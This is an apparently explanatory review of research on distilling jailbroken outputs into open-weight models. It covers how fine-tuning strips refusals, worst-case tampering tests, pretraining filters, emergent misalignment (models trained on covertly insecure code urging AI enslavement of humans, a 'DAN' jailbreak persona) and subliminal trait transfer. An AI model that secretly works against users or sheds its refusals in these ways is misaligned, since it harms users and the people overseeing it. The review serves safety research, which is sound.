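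Two hypothetical students each train on 100 examples and improve from a loss of 3 to a loss of 1. The first drops to 1 after a single example, so its loss above 1, summed over all the examples, is 2. The second improves by 0.02 with each example, so its sum is 101, and it had to absorb about fifty times as much. The first pattern suggests elicitation and the second suggests teaching.

According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information in a single example can often elicit a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap.

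Nobody has published this measure for the chemistry students, but several of Kaunismaa and colleagues' results provide indirect evidence. Placing 20 harmless questions and answers in the original student's prompt, without any training, recovered 17.5% of the gap. That is nearly half of the 38.8% that training recovered, although these answers did not go through the same length control. Much of this gain probably came from abilities Llama already had, since its weights had not changed. Adding more examples to the prompt did not help, while adding more training data often did. Performance on some tasks leveled off after 500 training examples, as expected from elicitation, but on others it was still rising at 10,000, which looks more like teaching.

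The researchers also tested for particular facts by measuring how often the student named a correct sequence of reactions on four tasks, before and after training on harmless answers. The rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly changed on the other two. They took the rise as evidence that the student had learned a dangerous fact from harmless data, but each rate comes from only 40 answers. A student that names a correct sequence 7% of the time would still name none in 40 answers about one time in 20, so the student may have known the fact before training. The fall from 23% to 0% is harder to attribute to chance, and it shows that training can make knowledge harder to elicit.

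When the researchers supplied the correct sequence in the prompt, the trained student generally used it at least as well as the original model did. Training therefore seems to have improved the student's general handling of chemistry, in addition to any effect on the facts it knew. The evidence favors a mixture of teaching and elicitation, but nobody has measured the proportions.

### Models that never learned the subject

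If a student's gains come partly from what it already knew, a student with a gap in its pretraining should be harder to improve. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on a general collection of text and others on the same collection without documents relevant to biological threats. The stricter of two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored at chance on one form of the biothreat test and did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

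The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier methods for suppressing knowledge after a model has learned it generally failed within a few hundred steps.

For comparison, the chemistry student models trained on 9.7 million tokens four times, or about 39 million tokens in total. They may have improved on so much less data because Llama 3.3 70B had already been trained on a great deal of chemistry. The subjects, tests and model sizes all differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

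The biothreat test was multiple choice, which is very different from asking a model for a plan, and scores on such tests can be misleading. In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to contain false information. They hoped this would make dangerous knowledge harder to learn, but the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A student's score on such a test could therefore rise after it trained on a teacher's wrong answers.

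The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a document could also read it without the model's help.

A much weaker filter seems to have had little effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. A fact that appears many times in the data will usually still be there after half its copies are removed.

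*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how long the effects of even strict filtering would last. The study used models that predict the building blocks of proteins. Removing viral proteins from pretraining made the models worse at viral tasks and left other tasks almost untouched, and the effect was greater in larger models. Training on the removed proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, this cost at most about $80 in computing time.

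Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about 50 dollars, provided that a suitable dataset is available. The *Deep Ignorance* result is impressive compared with earlier safeguards, but 305 million tokens is a small amount of training by current standards. A filtered model is protected mainly by the difficulty of finding the right data. Neither study used a teacher's harmful answers as that data, so it is not known how well jailbroken outputs would work.

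### OpenAI's worst-case training

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, using biology data and a web browser for one set of runs and hacking challenges for the other. OpenAI's o3 helped make one dataset by inserting errors into biology protocols for gpt-oss to find, but this was not distillation in the usual sense.

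The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. These two causes are easy to confuse. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and after training it scored higher than human experts. Most of that increase cannot be new knowledge. The chemistry results don't have this problem because those students were already not refusing before training.

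Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below o3 on almost all of OpenAI's biology tests and was worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to existing risks. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, and OpenAI had an interest in it. However, the comparison was unfavorable to gpt-oss in one respect, because the other open-weight models did not receive this training and might have scored higher with it.

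An attempt like this sets a minimum for what an attacker could achieve, because someone may later find a better method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behavior under realistic tampering. The study also did not test the method that worked best in chemistry, which was to train the student on a much stronger teacher's answers in a closely related field.

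### Later results in cybersecurity

OpenAI's training runs on hacking produced little improvement, and the researchers found supervised training on examples "minimally effective" in a brief trial. Other groups have since had more success. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that training on 486 recordings of solved capture-the-flag challenges raised a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model's score on cybersecurity tests from 22.0% to 31.9%. The results may differ because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, leaving less untapped ability for a few more examples to bring out.

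In the most informative follow-up, *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a defensive task, repairing security flaws in software. One teacher was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini, which supplied 1,194 successful repair sessions. The other was the largest Gemma itself. These were ordinary outputs on a legitimate task, so the study provides no direct evidence about jailbroken ones, but it separates the effect of a stronger teacher from the effect of practice.

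| Student | Before training | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8.7% | 16.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0% | 10.7% | 9.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini repaired 74.0% of the 150 flaws in the test, so the largest student recovered 92% of the gap to its closed teacher, compared with 12% for the middle student and 5% for the smallest. A stronger teacher helped a great deal only when the student was already good. The middle student repaired just one more flaw with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher than with Gemma.

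The students also improved in different ways. Before training, the middle student kept editing code without testing it, and completed a cycle of editing and checking on only 20.7% of tasks. Training raised this to 82.7%, but its success rate on the tasks where it checked its work stayed flat, so it had learned a working habit. The largest student already checked its work on 92.7% of tasks, and its success rate on those rose by 10 points, which is better evidence of greater skill. It also fixed 10 flaws that neither it nor its teacher had fixed before, though some of these fixes could be luck, since a model's results vary between attempts.

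The largest Gemma improved by training on its own successful repairs, but the chemistry students gained little or nothing from training on their own answers. A likely reason is that Lbath and colleagues could run each repair and discard the failures. Anyone who collects hacking solutions from a closed model can run the same check, so even an unreliable teacher can yield a clean training set. Someone who collects jailbroken answers about chemical weapons cannot test them without a laboratory, so the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes.

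## Experiments on whether the student still refuses

The student models in the chemistry experiments had already stopped refusing before distillation, so evidence of how distillation affects refusals has to come from other experiments. Training on a few dozen harmful answers removes most of a model's refusals, and training on ordinary helpful answers often removes some of them. Even training on a teacher's own refusals can make a student easier to jailbreak. None of these experiments was designed to test training on jailbroken outputs from a closed model, so they provide only indirect evidence about its effects.

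### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with the base models they came from. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The probabilities that the chat and base models assigned to the tokens of harmful answers differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less after that. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

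The probability that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here *h*₁ is the answer's first token and *h*_{>1} is the rest. Safety training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor, and a little further training can then reverse that change.

Suppose a student begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and goes on to answer in 90% of the cases where it says "Sure", so it answers 0.9% of harmful requests. It is then trained on answers that begin with "Sure". Training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, so the push is 0.99 for "Sure" but 0.1 for a later word that already has a probability of 0.9. If each training step multiplies the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry" by seven, the share of replies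 that begin with "Sure" rises from 1% to 7%, then 33%, then 78%. After three steps, the student answers 70% of harmful requests, even though its behavior after the first word hasn't changed.

Later work supports this picture but shows that refusals need not be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly safety training suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average score was 3.3 for a standard method and 9.0 for a method that trains in stages. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a signal in models' internal activity that marks an answer as harmful and grows clearer as the answer gets longer. However, the signal is weak in the answer's own tokens and shows up clearly only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So the model has the information needed to stop midway but makes little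 use of it during normal generation.

### Training on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens, as in the invented example.

Newer and larger models are no more resistant. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 283 questions about biological weapons. After training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73% of the questions, up from almost none, and the 405-billion-parameter version answered 80%, up from 3%.

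Neither experiment distilled a closed model. But the training loss doesn't depend on who wrote the answers, so jailbroken outputs that begin by complying should have much the same effect. Anyone who trained a student on thousands of them to teach it chemistry would probably also remove its refusals. Editing the weights, as in abliterated models, removes refusals without training on harmful answers.

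### Training on ordinary helpful answers

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* measured the effect of ordinary helpful data on three small chat models, using a public set of about 15,000 everyday instructions. The teachers were larger open-weight models from the same families, and the students learned from the teachers' full output probabilities as well as from reference answers. On HarmBench, the compliance rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for the Llama student, from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen and from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma. Gemma's rate rose much more on SORRY-Bench, from 16.0% to 51.4%. On AdvBench, all three students still refused at least 94% of requests.

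The results depended partly on how the training data was formatted. The figures above come from training on data in chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. When the researchers used the same data as plain text, Qwen's HarmBench rate stayed at 17.8% and Gemma's reached only 14.3%, but Llama's still rose to 29.8%. They also located the direction in each model's internal activity that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Plain-text training left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. After chat-format training, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75.

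The researchers suggest that training on many helpful replies in chat format overwrites the student's association between that format and refusing. This explanation fits the results for Gemma and Qwen better than those for Llama. When the Llama student used the chat format and its teacher used plain text, the student's HarmBench rate was 13.4%, less than half the rate when both used plain text.

How much training weakens refusals also depends on the task. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three standard datasets, without a teacher. Its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations and to 15.4% after database queries, but only to 3.3% after school mathematics. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% on all three. A developer who distills millions of coding answers may therefore unintentionally weaken a student's refusals, but the subject of the data alone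 is not enough to predict by how much.

### Training on the teacher's refusals

Adding safe answers to harmful requests as a remedy can make a model refuse less. Dombrowski and colleagues also trained their models on small sets of safe answers, many of them refusals. After training on only 50 of these, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of the questions about biological weapons, about as many as after the 51 harmful answers. After 1,000, it answered 86%. The sets mixed refusals with harmless help and polite replies to offensive questions, so the experiment cannot show which kind of answer weakened the model's refusals.

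Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's closed o1-mini and trained three open-weight students on its answers, which were overwhelmingly safe. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these test prompts.

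| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When the researchers repeated the training, the increases for Gemma and Qwen were statistically significant, but Llama's small increase was not. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of a small added set made little difference. Using other learning rates or training for longer also made little difference.

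One of the three explanations Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer is that many of o1-mini's safe answers are "boundary" cases, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully or play along with part of a risky scenario. A model judge put 33.1% of the answers in this group and classed 57.2% as simple refusals. The table's last column supports this explanation, since two of the students became safer than they were at the start. The smaller size of the training set may also have helped, but the researchers did not test this by comparing it with a random selection of the same size.

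The second explanation, which the study did not test separately, is that students amplify the teacher's occasional unsafe answers. The third is that narrow training makes a student forget earlier knowledge. All three students got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score falling from 70.4% to 62.6%. But Llama's score fell about as far, to 61.5%, when it trained on simple refusals and became safer. Forgetting may therefore explain the lower mathematics scores, but it does not explain well why the students refused less.

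Some of the increase in unsafe answers from Qwen may have come from better Swahili rather than fewer refusals. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were incoherent or irrelevant, and a model can't give harmful advice in a language it can't write sensibly. After training, fewer answers were incoherent or irrelevant, and more were unsafe.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small open-weight models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by its large reasoning model R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own open-weight model rather than jailbreaking another company's. The six are useful because the original Qwen and Llama models are public and DeepSeek gave them only this one round of training, whereas most released models go through several rounds with unpublished data.

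The 70-billion-parameter model gives the cleanest comparison, since it started from Llama 3.3 70B, which already refused many harmful requests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that distillation made it less safe on all four of the paper's English tests. The share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of 5,694 prompts, from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to misuse a code interpreter, from 27.1% to 22.3% on requests to help with cyberattacks, and from 4% to zero in simulated phishing conversations. The distilled model was also slightly better at persuading its phishing target. It was no more willing than the original to answer harmless questions.

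Distillation can evidently strengthen refusals in one language even when it weakens them in another. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a study from the telecom company China Unicom, tested the same pair of models in Chinese. The distilled 70B model refused slightly more risky questions than the original (55.1% against 52.5%) and gave about half as many harmful answers (3.5% against 6.9%). The researchers think Llama had seen little Chinese and learned to handle Chinese questions better from DeepSeek's data.

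China Unicom's results, averaged over all six models, are mixed. The refusal rate fell from 60.7% to 59.4%, and the share of responsible answers fell from 55.6% to 50.7%. Harmful answers also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%, but more than half of that drop came from the smallest model, a mathematics specialist that had given harmful answers 15.8% of the time. The 14B and 32B models gave a few harmful answers, while their counterparts had given none.

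China Unicom compared the smaller models with chat versions of Qwen and Llama. But according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the 7B and 8B students started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no chat training. If so, these two students never had the chat versions' refusals, and the comparison does not show that distillation removed them.

The same study found that the 8B student's decision to refuse can depend on the first sentence of its reasoning, with similar openings leading reliably to opposite outcomes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moves towards a refusal more gradually, though the two models differ in many ways besides distillation. The study suggests that a distilled student may copy the appearance of deliberation without its full function, which would be a version of shallow refusal for reasoning models.

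Reasoning may also weaken refusals by itself. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Switching reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B. Some of what Zhou and colleagues measured may therefore come from learning to reason at length rather than from anything particular to R1's answers.

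### Restoring refusals with safety data

Developers can train refusals back in with a small amount of well-chosen data. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) first tried the simplest approach, training three of the R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B on 1,000 of R1's own safe answers to harmful requests. They added 100 harmless questions to discourage needless refusals. The compliance rates below are averages over plain harmful requests and two kinds of jailbreak.

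| Model | Compliance before | After R1's safe answers | After redesigned answers | Reasoning score, before and after redesigned answers | Harmless requests refused, before and after redesigned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 58.4, 58.9 | 0.8%, 6.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 47.2, 41.9 | 2.6%, 5.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 73.5, 73.4 | 2.0%, 7.3% |
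| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 80.0, 76.6 | 2.7%, 10.7% |

R1's safe answers worked poorly because of what the researchers call weak vacillation, in which R1 rejects the harmful request but hesitates over the harmless-looking framing around it, such as a role the user asked it to play. A safety filter did not catch this. When the researchers removed every other risky pattern from the training data, the 7B model's compliance rate did not fall. When they removed weak vacillation as well, it fell from 45% to 21%. o1-mini's boundary answers caused a very similar problem. In both cases, a careful teacher's partial engagement seems to have taught the student to engage too.

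R1 also wrote the redesigned answers, after the researchers instructed it to refuse immediately. These answers worked much better, but the Llama model lost about five points on mathematics and coding tests, while two of the Qwen models lost almost nothing. All four models refused more harmless requests. The safety tests used only 50 harmful questions, so small differences between models are unreliable.

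Stock refusals with no reasoning were much less reliable. They left the 7B model's compliance rate at 63.3% and cut the 32B model's reasoning score from 73.5 to 54.4. They did work well against attacks on Qwen3-14B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues got their best results with simple refusals, but they did not train their students to write out reasoning.

Other groups have restored refusals with more data and with less. China Unicom used about 50,000 examples, which raised the six distilled models' average refusal rate to 66.9%, above that of the original chat models, and halved their rate of harmful answers to 1.6%. Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Across the whole R1 series, the paper's average refusal rates rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, a gain of 8.39 points, although its introduction gives the gain as 18.39. *R1-ACT* (2025) retrained an 8B model on 1,000 examples in 90 minutes, using one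 graphics card. Latif and colleagues used only 30 prompts to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer while keeping most of its mathematical ability. However, the same Claude model judged the answers in training and in testing, so VibeThinker may partly have learned to give answers that this judge rates well.

A developer can also protect refusals while distilling. Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens. Training on conversation summaries then raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's compliance rate to only 3.2%, compared with 23.4% without the penalty. The penalty barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it lowered accuracy on mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%. Even when the training data were harmful answers, it held compliance to 4.6%. However, a developer who wants a compliant model can leave the penalty out.

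Qi and colleagues also tried to make the refusals deeper by training the model to refuse even after a harmful answer had been started for it. This reduced the rate of harmful answers after such openings from at least 42% to less than 5%, but the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

### Why lost refusals matter more in larger models

A model that answers every dangerous question does little harm if its answers are wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply a model's accuracy *a* on questions related to a dangerous subject by its compliance rate *c* on harmful requests. They call the product its effective dangerous capabilities. The safety gap is how much the product rises when someone removes the model's refusals:

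$$\text{Safety gap} = a_{\text{after}}\,c_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}\,c_{\text{before}}$$

These are the results for biology, with the 51 harmful answers as the means of removal. The gaps follow from the study's rounded scores.

| Llama model | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
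| 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals hardly changed accuracy, so the larger models already had the knowledge. The 1B and 405B models look almost equally safe with refusals in place, but without them the 405B model's score is about twice the 1B model's, partly because it knows more and partly because it complied more often after the same training. The gap between a model's scores with and without refusals generally grows with size, but it is slightly smaller for the 70B model than for the 8B, because the 70B already answered 18% of the harmful requests before its refusals were removed.

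Fine-tuning also damages large models less than small ones. On harmless trivia questions, the 1B model's quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.58 after training on the harmful answers, while the 405B model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92.

The product is a rough measure. The accuracy score comes from a multiple-choice test, as in *Deep Ignorance*, and guessing alone would score 25%. Using the product also means assuming that knowledge is fixed. This is reasonable for training on 51 short answers but not for distillation from a stronger teacher, which improved the chemistry students' answers.

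## Experiments on wider changes in the student's behavior

Besides weakening a student's refusals, training on unsafe answers might lead it to give dangerous advice to people who asked for something innocent, or to delete files it was supposed to look after. Some kinds of bad training data do have these broader effects. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not have them in the closest available experiment, but there appears to be no published experiment that used a closed model's jailbroken outputs.

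### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. Some answers called for AIs to enslave humans. Others expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning.

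A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. About 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original GPT-4o's. Evans reports substantially higher rates for GPT-4.1, a stronger model, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study and its follow-ups.

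Insecure code alone does not cause the misalignment. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as education, the trained model showed almost no misalignment. Training on secure code produced none. The misalignment seems to come from training on examples in which an assistant secretly works against a user who trusts it.

Evans offers a tentative explanation. A malicious assistant would write secretly insecure code much more often than a well-behaved one, so each training step can make the training answers more likely by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only when it writes code would be enough to produce these answers, but the training data contain no examples of good behavior on other subjects, so nothing confines the change to code.

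### The control model trained to comply

The researchers also checked whether the training had simply undone GPT-4o's safety training, as a jailbreak does temporarily. They fine-tuned another copy on a dataset in which 2% of the examples showed the assistant complying with a harmful request and the rest were harmless. This model answered many more harmful requests but gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often but still refused most harmful requests.

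This control is the closest test of what jailbroken outputs might do to a student. In its harmful examples, as in jailbroken outputs, the assistant complies without deceiving the user, no matter how much the answer might harm other people.

Suppose a model can behave like a careful assistant, an obedient one that answers anything, or a malicious one, and that training shifts it towards whichever character best fits the training examples.

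| Character | Share before training | Chance of writing secretly insecure code | Share after two insecure-code examples | Chance of answering a harmful request | Share after two compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 89.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Obedient | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 90% | 98.9% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 99.6% | 90% | 1.0% |

The calculation multiplies each character's old share by its chance of producing each training example, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Compliant answers can never raise the malicious share above about 1% here, because the obedient character is equally likely to give them and started out a hundred times more common. Real training does not perform this calculation, and the starting shares are made up. The result also depends on the jailbroken outputs reading like an obedient assistant's. If a jailbreak gets the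 teacher to answer like a gleeful villain, the malicious character is more likely than the obedient one to produce the text, and its share grows with every example.

The control also differs from the real case because harmful examples were only a small part of its training data. A dataset made up entirely of jailbroken outputs might have a stronger effect. Errors in the jailbroken answers could matter too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on sets of incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and every set made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Jailbroken answers can also contain subtle mistakes, and a student might learn from them to mislead its users.

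### Later evidence on compliance

Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rewarded for answering every request and never trained to refuse harmful ones. On 44 questions, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned. These were limited to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model did not show general misalignment. This supports the finding from the compliance-trained control, although OpenAI made this model compliant in a different way. The misaligned answers also show that a merely compliant model can harm people who did not ask for anything harmful.

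Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made the helpful-only and ordinary versions of GPT-4o about equally misaligned. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad advice, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A student that has lost its refusals might therefore be easier to corrupt in later reinforcement learning, even if it was not broadly misaligned beforehand.

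Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured refusals and misalignment separately. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behavior before training and *r*′ is the rate after it, the shift is

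$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5, half of the largest rise possible. The averages over the behaviors and datasets were:

| Model | Average shift in bad behavior | Change in refusal rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | +3.8 |
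| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.0 |

The two smaller Gemma models behaved worse while refusing slightly more often, so wider misalignment does not require a loss of refusals. The study cannot show whether a model can lose refusals without becoming more widely misaligned, because none of the 13 datasets consisted of compliant answers to harmful requests. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset, and Ministral lost some general ability, which may explain part of its change in behavior.

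On average across these models, training on the insecure-code dataset produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although it did increase discrimination. The two newest models changed least. Qwen3.8 may have changed little because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Today's students may be less prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o was, but the eight questions alone are not enough to show this, because 68% of pairs of trained models with identical scores on them differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

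### A worse character or weaker inhibitions

Some researchers think emergent misalignment is mostly a loss of inhibitions. The post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that training on insecure code removes OpenAI's controls and moves the model back towards the original text predictor. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also treats the effect as an erosion of safety training. If they are right, there is less difference between a compliant student and a misaligned one, and any training that removes refusals might also cause some broader misbehavior.

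Lost inhibitions may explain some of the offensive answers, but they do not explain why bad advice misaligns a model that had few inhibitions to begin with. They also do not easily explain why the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Base models, which have no safety training to lose, became misaligned after the same training, as did the helpful-only GPT-4o.

Evidence from inside the models does suggest some overlap between emergent misalignment and jailbreaking. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training strengthens internal features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Artificially strengthening single features in well-behaved models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Wang and colleagues found that some misaligned reasoning models referred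 to themselves as "DAN", a character from a well-known jailbreak. A student trained on answers in such a character's voice might learn other behavior besides compliance. The control experiment was not designed to test this.

Misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves, so asking a student about its own character is a poor safety test. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts for 65% to 97% of the test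 questions.

### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could find the bad behavior in the training data of these experiments. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from data that show no visible sign of them, which is called subliminal learning. They told a teacher in its system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then took a student that started from the same base model and trained it on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. The student often came to prefer owls. According to The Decoder, problematic behavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

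How strongly a teacher's trait transfers to a student depends on the training method and the amount of data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. Students named the cat as their favorite animal 3% of the time when all their weights were trained, and 87% of the time with the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect came from using LoRA. But with 500,000 lists, Feng and colleagues found strong transfer even when they trained all the weights. The large distillation campaigns collected far more exchanges than that, so training all of a student's weights would not necessarily protect it.

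Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect when teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step of size ε that lowers a loss *L*, which could measure how rarely it praises owls:

$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$$

The student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on some inputs *x*. Let *J*ₓ be the table of numbers that describes how each output on *x* changes when each weight changes slightly. The gap between the teacher's and the student's outputs is then about *J*ₓΔ_T. If the student minimizes the squared gap, its step, with learning rate α, is

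$$\Delta_S = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J_x^{\top} J_x\right] \Delta_T$$

For small steps, the resulting change in the loss *L* of the student is

$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J_x \Delta_T \rVert^2\right] \le 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so imitating the teacher cannot push the student away from the trait. It moves the student towards the trait unless the teacher's step left all of its outputs on those inputs unchanged. The inputs do not have to be related to owls. A similar calculation works for the token loss that language models use. But the theorem covers only one small step and does not give the size of the effect after thousands of steps.

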